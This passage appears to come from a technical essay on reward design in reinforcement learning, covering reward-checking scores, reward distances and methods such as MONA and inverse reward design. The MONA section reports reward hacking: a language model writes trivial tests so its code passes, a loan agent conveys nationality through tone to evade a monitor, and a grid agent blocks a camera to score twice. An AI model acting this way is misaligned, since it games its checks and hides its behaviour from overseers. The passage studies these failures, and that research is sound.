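For the two reward functions, the results were 0.11 km and 1.02 km per collision. The second result uses a crash return of about −2,342, calculated from the reward formula, although the paper's appendix prints −515.71. Knox and colleagues estimated from US crash statistics that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where this standard doesn't apply.

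The equation also shows how large a penalty would be needed. Rearranging it gives the number of safe trips per crash at the point of indifference:

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(parked)]

The reward function with the 0.11 km result is for crossing an intersection, a trip of about 20 metres. Arriving returns 0.8 and staying parked returns −1, a difference of 1.8. One collision per 2,000 km is one per 100,000 crossings, so for driving at that collision rate to be no better than staying parked, a crash would have to return about 180,000 less than staying parked. The reward function's designers set the collision penalty at 10. The comparison with human drivers is rough because crossing an intersection is probably more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary driving, but that could hardly account for a factor of 18,000.

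With a penalty that large, an agent that still drives badly would correctly learn to stay parked, and might never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the agent gets better.

They calculated all these returns without discounting, although eight of the nine papers appear to have trained their agents with γ below 1, because discounting in episodic tasks is usually there to help the learning algorithm and isn't part of the task. But the discount factor can change the result. In the intersection task, the car loses 0.01 every fifth of a second, so staying parked returns −1, assuming a time limit of 20 seconds. If the limit were longer than 202 seconds, staying parked would return less than the crash's −10.1, and this reward function would fail the first comparison too. With the γ of 0.99 used in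 training, staying parked never returns less than −1, however long the car waits.

Discounting can also make a distant crash barely affect the return. Knox and colleagues list one paper that used γ = 0.9 with ten steps per second, so the effective horizon was one second. A crash half a minute into the drive then changes the return at the start by less than a billionth of the crash penalty. The penalty matters once the crash is about a second away, but at 60 km/h that may be too late to brake. To predict what her agent will learn, a designer should therefore repeat the comparison with the discount factor she plans to use.

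### What the robot's designer would have to imagine

Suppose the delivery robot's designer makes this kind of comparison with b = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. She first compares delivering at once, which returns 0.914, with falling down the stairs, which returns 0. She then compares delivering with staying at the dock until the simulator stops the run after 200 steps, which returns 0.866. Delivering returns more in both comparisons, as she intended. If she let the run continue for 300 steps, staying would return 0.951, more than delivering, and she would see the mistake.

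The check therefore works only if she thinks of a run in which the robot stays at its dock, and makes that run long enough. Even a short wait is wrongly ranked above delivering at once, since staying for one step before delivering returns 0.9144, compared with 0.9135 for delivering at once. But she added the bonus to keep the battery charged, so she might well see nothing wrong with a short wait.

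Knox and colleagues compared a crash with a parked car because crashes are a familiar risk of driving. They also made a less obvious comparison, for a reward that measures the proportion of the route completed. Under this reward, a car that always stops halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Passengers would probably much prefer the second car.

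### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

Checking more runs makes it likelier that one of them will expose a mistake. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for comparing a reward function with a person's judgement of many runs, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks the runs, and a program calculates their returns and goes through them in pairs. The score is

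(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the returns put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs with equal returns that the person didn't consider equal, and Y counts pairs that only the person considered equal. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Each item can also be a gamble between runs, in which case the program uses its expected return.

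In the paper's example, arriving returns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The reward function's ranking matches the person's on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

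Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, using the grid of food and water where many experts had written faulty rewards. Participants saw a supposed domain expert's ranking of 12 runs and chose the better of two reward functions for that expert. They chose correctly 65 percent of the time with only the reward functions and the ranking, 93 percent when they also had the score, and 95 percent when they had both the score and a chart of the two rankings. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of the mental workload was 3.19 without the score, 1.96 with it, and 1.83 with the score and the chart. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

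This study used the task metric in place of a real expert, and used the same metric to decide which reward function was better. The result therefore shows that the score helps when the ranking is reliable, but not how well the score would work with a real expert's ranking, which would also take time to produce.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), participants had the harder job of setting the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and all 11 participants could see what return their weights gave to each run. Six also saw the score. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of runs on average, compared with 20 percent for the other five (p = 0.042). The six also reported a 30 percent lower workload,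 but still changed their weights about 44 times, compared with 50 in the other group.

The groups were so small that the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The standard errors of the two landing rates were 18 and 20 percentage points. Still, a single number may have helped a lot, even though the other group could have worked it out from the returns on their screens.

Muslimani and colleagues also used a program to choose the weights. They replaced the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns, so that a learning algorithm could increase the score step by step. The resulting agents landed on the pad in 70 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent for agents trained with the simulator's standard reward function. Fitting the weights to 148 human judgements therefore didn't guarantee a reward function that trains a reliable lander.

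A reward function can also score high and still have the wrong optimal policy, because every pair counts equally. Twelve runs make 66 pairs. Suppose the delivery robot's rewards put 65 of them in the right order and get one wrong by giving a higher return to staying at the dock than to delivering. The score is then (65 − 1)/66, or 0.97, but the optimal policy is still to stay.

### Can search supply the missing runs?

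Muslimani and colleagues warn that if all the runs come from one part of the environment, the score may miss mistakes elsewhere. In the grid study, they collected varied runs from agents partly trained on different reward functions. Scores based on 12 such runs correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200. That is encouraging for a small grid, but even the 1,200 runs may not have included every kind of behaviour that matters.

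Random behaviour would be a poor source of runs for checking the delivery robot's reward function. If the robot tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to leave the dock, the chance that it stays for the 244 steps needed to earn more than a delivery would is less than one in 10⁷³. Runs from a partly trained robot might not help either, because it can keep leaving the dock early for most of its training.

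The designer could instead train a separate agent on each part of the reward. An agent that receives only the charging bonus gains nothing by leaving the dock, so it would learn to stay there much faster. She could then calculate the return of its runs under the full reward function. This requires some training, but it may reveal extreme behaviour sooner than training on the combined reward would.

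A designer can also check a reward function using a run she has already seen. If the run contains undesirable behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

A test like Ng and Russell's starts with the policy the designer wants and checks whether changing one action at a time raises the return. For the delivery robot, waiting one step before delivering raises the return by 0.0009, so delivering at once fails the test. The designer can find this problem without imagining a robot that waits forever.

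For a large task, though, the designer would need to choose an action for every state, including states she has never thought about. If she had such a policy, she might not need to train an agent. She would also have to estimate the returns from simulated runs, and random variation could easily hide a difference of 0.0009.

These searches can prove that a reward function is faulty, but only an exhaustive one can prove that it is sound. To prove a fault, a search only has to find a run that is clearly bad and has a high return, such as the one where the robot stays for 300 steps, even if that isn't the optimal policy. But a search can miss rare behaviour, such as entering a 30-digit code at the dock. A person also has to recognise that any behaviour it does find is bad, which may be hard from a video, as with the robot that scratched a patient's itch.

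### Measuring the distance to a trusted reward

If the designer already has a reward function she trusts, she can compare a new one with it directly. Researchers have developed distances for this that first remove differences that don't affect how policies rank, such as a doubling of every reward. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other would count that doubling as a difference, and it would make two sets of very small rewards look similar even if they ranked all policies in opposite orders.

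Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, which ignores positive scaling and potential-based shaping. To remove the shaping, it replaces the reward for each transition from s to s′ with

r(s,a,s′) + average of [γr(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γr(S,A,S′)]

where S, A and S′ are independently drawn states and actions. If the designer shapes the rewards with a potential Φ, the first term changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and the average changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

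EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics. It even compares rewards for impossible transitions, such as a jump from the dock straight to the customer's door, because these might be possible in another environment. In return, Gleave and colleagues can prove a guarantee that holds whatever the dynamics are. If an agent is optimal for the new reward function, its regret, meaning the return it loses under the trusted one, is at most

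16K · ‖r‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖r‖ measures the overall size of the trusted rewards. K depends on how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make.

This guarantee is of little use for the delivery robot. Counting the end of the episode as a state, the robot has 11 states and two actions, which gives 242 conceivable transitions. If we weight them all equally and treat both actions as rolling once the robot has left the dock, the EPIC distance between a reward for delivery alone and the reward with b = 0.01 is about 0.0036. Because K is 242, the bound on the regret is more than 1,400, while the robot's actual regret is 0.914. Raising b from 0.009 to 0.01 stops the robot from delivering, but it increases the distance only from 0.0033 to 0.0036.

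*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) presents a distance called DARD, which also removes shaping but uses the environment's dynamics to do so. It uses next states that the environment would produce, whereas EPIC draws them at random. This matters for reward functions learned from data, which can give meaningless values for transitions far from their training data. The paper's experiments suggest that DARD predicts how well agents will do if the dynamics are much the same in use as they were during the check, but the paper doesn't prove a bound on regret.

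*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) goes further by defining a family of distances that treat two reward functions as equivalent exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Besides scaling and shaping, these distances ignore how a reward is divided among an action's possible next states, as long as the average is the same. For example, a reward of 1 for either result of a fair coin flip is equivalent to a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails.

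One way to calculate a STARC distance is to pick any policy π and replace every reward with the average of

r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

over the possible next states, where V(s) is the expected return of π from state s. The result is then divided by its overall size to remove differences of scale.

For the delivery robot, we can take π to be "always roll". Every rolling move then becomes 0, because a robot that rolls is doing what π would do. Only staying at the dock has another value, b + 0.99·0.9135 − 0.9135, which equals b − 0.009135. Dividing by the size leaves −1 if b is below 0.009135 and +1 if it is above. The distance from the reward for delivery alone is therefore zero for b = 0.009 and the largest possible for b = 0.01. STARC switches at exactly the bonus where the robot's behaviour does. (The robot has only one real choice. In larger tasks, the distance can also take values in between.)

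| Distance | Differences it ignores | Uses the dynamics? | Guarantee about regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | scale, shaping | no | upper limit, for optimal policies only |
| DARD | scale, shaping | yes | none |
| STARC | scale, shaping, division among next states | yes | upper and lower limits, for all policies |

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward function, even if the agent doesn't reach the optimal policy. They also prove that a large distance means a large worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem because it applies to a single environment. The designer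 therefore has to recalculate it when the corridor gets longer, which requires knowing the new dynamics.

All three distances compare a reward function with a trusted one, which Gleave and colleagues concede is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several reward functions learned with different methods or data, because if many are close together, they are more likely to be right. That would help with independent errors, but less so if people tend to reward good states, as most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study did, because several reward functions could then agree on the same mistake.

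The distances are most useful when a designer has a correct reward function that is hard to learn from and wants to check an easier version of it.

### Solving a small version exactly

A designer with no trusted reward function can build a small model of the task and use value iteration to compute the optimal policy for her own reward function, which is how Booth and colleagues tested their participants' rewards. She doesn't need to think of the bad behaviour in advance, because value iteration finds the best of all possible policies in the model. Suppose she models the delivery robot in a corridor only three moves long. With b = 0.01, staying returns 1.00 and delivering returns 0.99² = 0.980, so the optimal policy is to stay, and she discovers her mistake.

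But a reward function can pass in the small model and fail in the full task. With b = 0.0095, staying returns 0.95, which is less than delivering returns in the three-move corridor, so the optimal policy there is to deliver. In the real corridor of ten moves, delivering returns 0.914, so the optimal policy is to stay. The experts' reward functions failed in a similar way when the food and water were farther apart.

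She would learn more from solving corridors of several lengths. With three, four and five moves, delivering returns 0.980, 0.970 and 0.961. The return falls by about 0.01 per move, so she could predict it would soon drop below 0.95. This works because she knows the corridor's length will change. In a more complicated task, she may not know which difference between the model and the real environment matters.

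A small model can also leave out whatever makes a reward function fail, and its optimal policy is reliable only for the possibilities its builder included. If someone had modelled OpenAI's boat race with targets that never reappear, circling in the lagoon would not have been worthwhile, and using the score as the reward would have looked harmless.

A model that matches the training environment perfectly may still not match the environment where the agent is later used. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C, which the user prefers in that order. Suppose the reward function mistakenly ranks C above B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, and solving the model exactly doesn't reveal the mistake. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. The designer could find this error by also solving the model with A removed,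 but only if she thought to do so.

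## Can the objective be changed so that its best policy is easier to foresee?

A designer can change how the agent uses the rewards she sets, instead of checking what they will lead to. The agent can maximise the reward for one step at a time, treat the rewards as evidence of what she wants, or stay close to a policy she already accepts.

### Looking one step ahead

With γ = 0, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, so a designer can predict the best policy by reading the rewards one by one. But the delivery robot still never leaves its dock, because staying gives a reward of 0.01 and setting off gives 0. If the agent ignores the future, someone has to include the value of later outcomes in the immediate rewards.

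In TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a human trainer watches the agent and gives positive or negative feedback. The agent learns to predict the feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add predictions up over time, because the trainer has presumably already considered where each action leads.

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) studied what happens when an agent does add up future human rewards. It found that people give mostly positive feedback. In tasks that end at a goal, this creates loops, called positive circuits, that are worth more than finishing. Suppose a trainer gives the delivery robot 0.5 for each move towards the customer and a mildly encouraging 0.1 for each step at the dock. With γ = 0, the robot sets off, since 0.5 is more than 0.1. With γ = 0.99, it stays at the dock,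 since the ten moves to the customer are worth 4.78 in total and staying forever is worth 10.

They therefore recommend short horizons for such tasks. Long horizons worked much better when the task continued after the agent reached the goal. But the positive feedback caused problems again when the agent updated its estimates mostly for states near its current one, as agents in large environments tend to do.

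### Approval from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the same idea to agents that may find plans no human would understand. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state, the agent takes the action that maximises

r(s,a) + A(s,a)

where r is the ordinary reward and A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model. The agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that pays off on a later step, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

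Suppose the delivery robot's overseer forecasts exactly what each action is worth if the robot delivers from then on. Setting off scores 0 + 0.9135 = 0.9135. Staying scores 0.01 + 0.9044 = 0.9144, where 0.9044 is the value of leaving one step later. The robot therefore stays. It faces the same two scores at every later step, so it never leaves, even though each forecast assumes it will leave by the next step.

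This is consistent with a theorem in the paper that if the forecasts are the values of some expert policy, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert under r. Staying forever earns more than delivering here because r includes the faulty bonus.

The overseer can fix this by raising its approval for leaving. If that exceeds the approval for staying by more than 0.01, the robot leaves, however long the corridor or slippery the floor. The designer can now safely compare one bonus with one approval, the comparison that misled her at γ = 0.99, although someone still has to know that the robot should leave.

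### What MONA prevented, and what it cost

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforced the choice of tests, and after about 500 training steps the model was writing trivial ones. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less training reward than the model trained the ordinary way but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

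In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its score.

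The third setting is a four-by-four grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the MONA team's released data that the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. For MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

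That result depends on a perfect overseer, because the researchers took the approvals from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath replaced them with approvals from simple classifiers trained on sample runs. His best agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so his result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

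The source of the approval also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the outcome as the approval. The agent soon went back to conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed model responded to it. The overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether a plan looks good, without waiting to see how it turns out, even though designers normally learn about their mistakes from outcomes.

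The drawback is that the agent can't learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. For example, Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be unlikely to find a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder. They also list failures that MONA doesn't address. A model can still cheat within one step, for instance by writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test, so the designer has to keep steps short enough to judge. In a fourth setting, a series of auctions, the ordinary agents never settled into the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent, so the comparison was inconclusive.

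The three settings show that MONA removes a known multi-step trick when single steps are easy to judge. But the researchers designed each setting around such a trick, and two of the three have only two steps. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues change how the agent interprets the rewards, without changing the horizon. A designer usually has certain environments in mind when she writes a reward function. In inverse reward design, the agent assumes only that her rewards produce good behaviour in those environments, and infers which intended rewards would make that true.

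The inference needs a model of the designer. Let V be the return, under the intended rewards, of the behaviour that the written rewards produce in the training environment. The model is

P(written rewards | intended rewards) ∝ exp(β·V)

A designer is thus more likely to write rewards that lead to behaviour she would like, and a higher β means she makes fewer mistakes. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for all the rewards she could have written turns it into a probability, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention. Computing that sum is slow because each term requires solving a planning problem, so the researchers approximate it with samples.

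Their main example is a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer prefers dirt, writes rewards for dirt, grass and the target, and forgets about lava. Her training map contains no lava, so every possible reward for lava produces the same behaviour there. The robot therefore treats the reward for lava as uncertain, whereas a robot that takes the written rewards literally drives through lava.

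A robot that is uncertain about the reward function may still enter the lava if it maximises expected reward, because it then behaves as if the average of all the possible reward functions were the true one. Instead, the robot draws a sample of possible reward functions and chooses the path whose worst-case reward is highest. It goes around the lava because some of the sampled functions give lava a very low reward.

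The worst case also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to all rewards under one hypothesis makes that hypothesis look better or worse without changing what the designer wants. Of the three reference points tested, typical behaviour in training worked best.

The method can also handle a mistake like the charging bonus. Suppose the designer chose b = 0.0095 while thinking of a corridor three moves long, where that bonus leads the robot to deliver. With the parcel's reward fixed at 1, every bonus below 0.0098 leads to delivery there, so the robot would consider them all about equally likely. If the possible bonuses go as low as −0.01, staying forever in the real corridor of ten moves could be worth as little as −1.00, while delivering is worth 0.914. The cautious robot therefore delivers, although following the rewards as written would keep it at its dock.

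But if she chose b = 0.01 for the ten-move corridor itself, the robot would wrongly infer that she wants it to stay there, because that is the behavior her rewards produce. Inverse reward design can correct rewards that fail elsewhere only if they worked in training, but many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that failed in layouts they knew could occur.

In the experiments, the robot avoided the lava even when its sensors gave it 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. It did less well when a classifier sorted each square into one of the known terrains, because the classifier could label lava as the target. The researchers picked the written rewards themselves or at random, so they didn't test the model of the designer on people. They acknowledge that the model allows only for unsystematic errors, whereas ranking states by how good they seem is a systematic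 error. The robot's caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

### A separate reward for each environment

If a reward function is only evidence about what the designer wants in one environment, she doesn't need a single function that works everywhere. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate one for each environment. They then multiply the probabilities from the model above to find intended rewards that fit all the functions she wrote.

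The delivery robot's designer could write b = 0.0095 for a three-move corridor and b = 0.003 for a hundred-move corridor, and the robot would deliver in both. The first value is evidence that the intended bonus is below 0.0098, and the second is evidence that it is below 0.0037. Together they suggest a bonus below 0.0037, which also makes the robot deliver in every corridor shorter than a hundred moves.

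In the first user study, 30 people set the rewards for types of terrain on five small maps. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Each participant designed a separate reward function for each environment and also a single one for all the environments. Averaged over the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time. The resulting rewards had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments.

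Separate design still did better when Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards, so the advantage wasn't due only to the inference.

In further studies, the advantage was largest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five on every map, each map was as hard as the whole problem, and with only two, both methods were easy. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Maps on which few reward functions produced the right path took people longer, but the rewards they led to worked better on other maps, because a smaller set of suitable rewards gives more information about the intended ones.

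Participants had an easier job than most designers. They saw the path the robot should take and adjusted sliders until the robot took it, so they didn't have to decide what good behaviour was or predict how the robot would respond to their settings. The study shows that matching behaviour in one environment at a time is easier than in five at once, but it doesn't test whether designers would choose the right environments.

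### Staying near a known policy

A third approach lets the agent maximise the written rewards but penalises it for moving away from a reference policy that the designer already finds acceptable. Developers who train language models on human preferences commonly penalise changes in action probabilities. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for penalising changes in discounted visits instead.

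The two penalties can rank changes differently by size. Suppose the delivery robot has no option to stay, and the reference policy falls down the stairs 1 percent of the time. Otherwise it rolls down the corridor, choosing the left or right side at random on each of the nine moves after the first. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of change in action probabilities, adds up the logarithm of how much more likely each chosen action has become. With this measure, the penalty is larger for always keeping left than for always falling down the stairs. Keeping left doubles the probability of nine actions, for a discounted total of 5.9, while falling makes one action a hundred times as likely, for a total of 4.6.

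The corresponding measure for visits is

χ² = Σ d(s,a)²/d_ref(s,a) − 1

where d and d_ref are the discounted visits of the new and the reference policy, scaled to add up to 1. (After an episode ends, the robot counts as remaining in a final state.) This gives 0.08 for keeping left and 1.08 for falling. One action can change everything that follows, and visits include what follows.

Visits also allow a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the written and the true rewards over the reference policy's visits, and suppose it is positive. Measure each policy's gain as the increase in its average reward per visit over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Then

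true gain ≥ [written gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)] / ρ

We can split the written rewards into a part proportional to the true ones and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with them. The leftover part averages zero under the reference policy. A new policy can raise that average only by changing how often it visits each state and action, and the χ² divergence between its visits and the reference policy's limits how much it can gain this way.

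Suppose the reference policy for the original robot, with b = 0.01, is to toss a coin at the dock on each step. The correlation is then above 0.9999, because both rewards are zero almost everywhere and 1 for the delivery. Even with this correlation, staying forever has no guaranteed gain, because its χ² is 100 and the resulting penalty of 0.105 far exceeds its written gain of 0.009. A robot that maximised the guaranteed gain would therefore keep tossing its coin. Its true return would be 0.904, compared with 0.914 for the best possible policy and zero for staying.

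Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in four settings: traffic control, epidemic rules, insulin dosing and a language model trained on human preferences. They found that penalising χ² over visits prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty did. The language model is a weaker test of whether it helps to penalise visits. If we treat each response as a single action, visits change only through the action probabilities, so this setting compares two formulas for the same change.

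The formula needs ρ, which the designer can't calculate without the true rewards, so she has to choose the strength of the penalty by other means. In large tasks she also has to estimate the visits. Farquhar and colleagues criticise penalties on action probabilities because a policy's distance from the starting policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous or hard to supervise it is, and because the right strength is hard to judge if nobody can detect the cheating. Basing the penalty on visits instead answers part of the first objection but not the second.

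### What must the designer still predict?

With one-step optimisation, the designer doesn't have to work out where a sum of rewards will lead, but she or her overseer has to judge the long-run worth of every action the agent might consider. Inverse reward design requires her to predict or test what her rewards will do in the training environment, and to describe the world in terms that could express what she left out. With separate rewards, she has less to predict at a time. A penalty on visits requires an acceptable policy to start from and some idea of how wrong her rewards could be.

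These requirements suit different mistakes. For example, the keypad at the robot's dock gives a reward of 1,000 for entering a code of 30 presses. A one-step agent gains nothing from the first 29 presses unless the overseer approves of them. If the reference policy never touches the keypad, any policy that does has an infinite χ² divergence from it. Inverse reward design helps only if the keypad was missing from the training environment. If the keypad was there and the best policy entered the code, the robot would treat that as evidence that the designer wanted the code entered.

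All three methods make the best policy easier to foresee partly by excluding policies that nobody foresaw, including the good ones. Suppose the keypad were instead a goods lift that would halve the trip, and the designer didn't know about it. An overseer who had never heard of the lift wouldn't approve of entering it, a cautious robot would avoid it as unfamiliar, and a robot held to a reference policy that never used the lift couldn't use it either.
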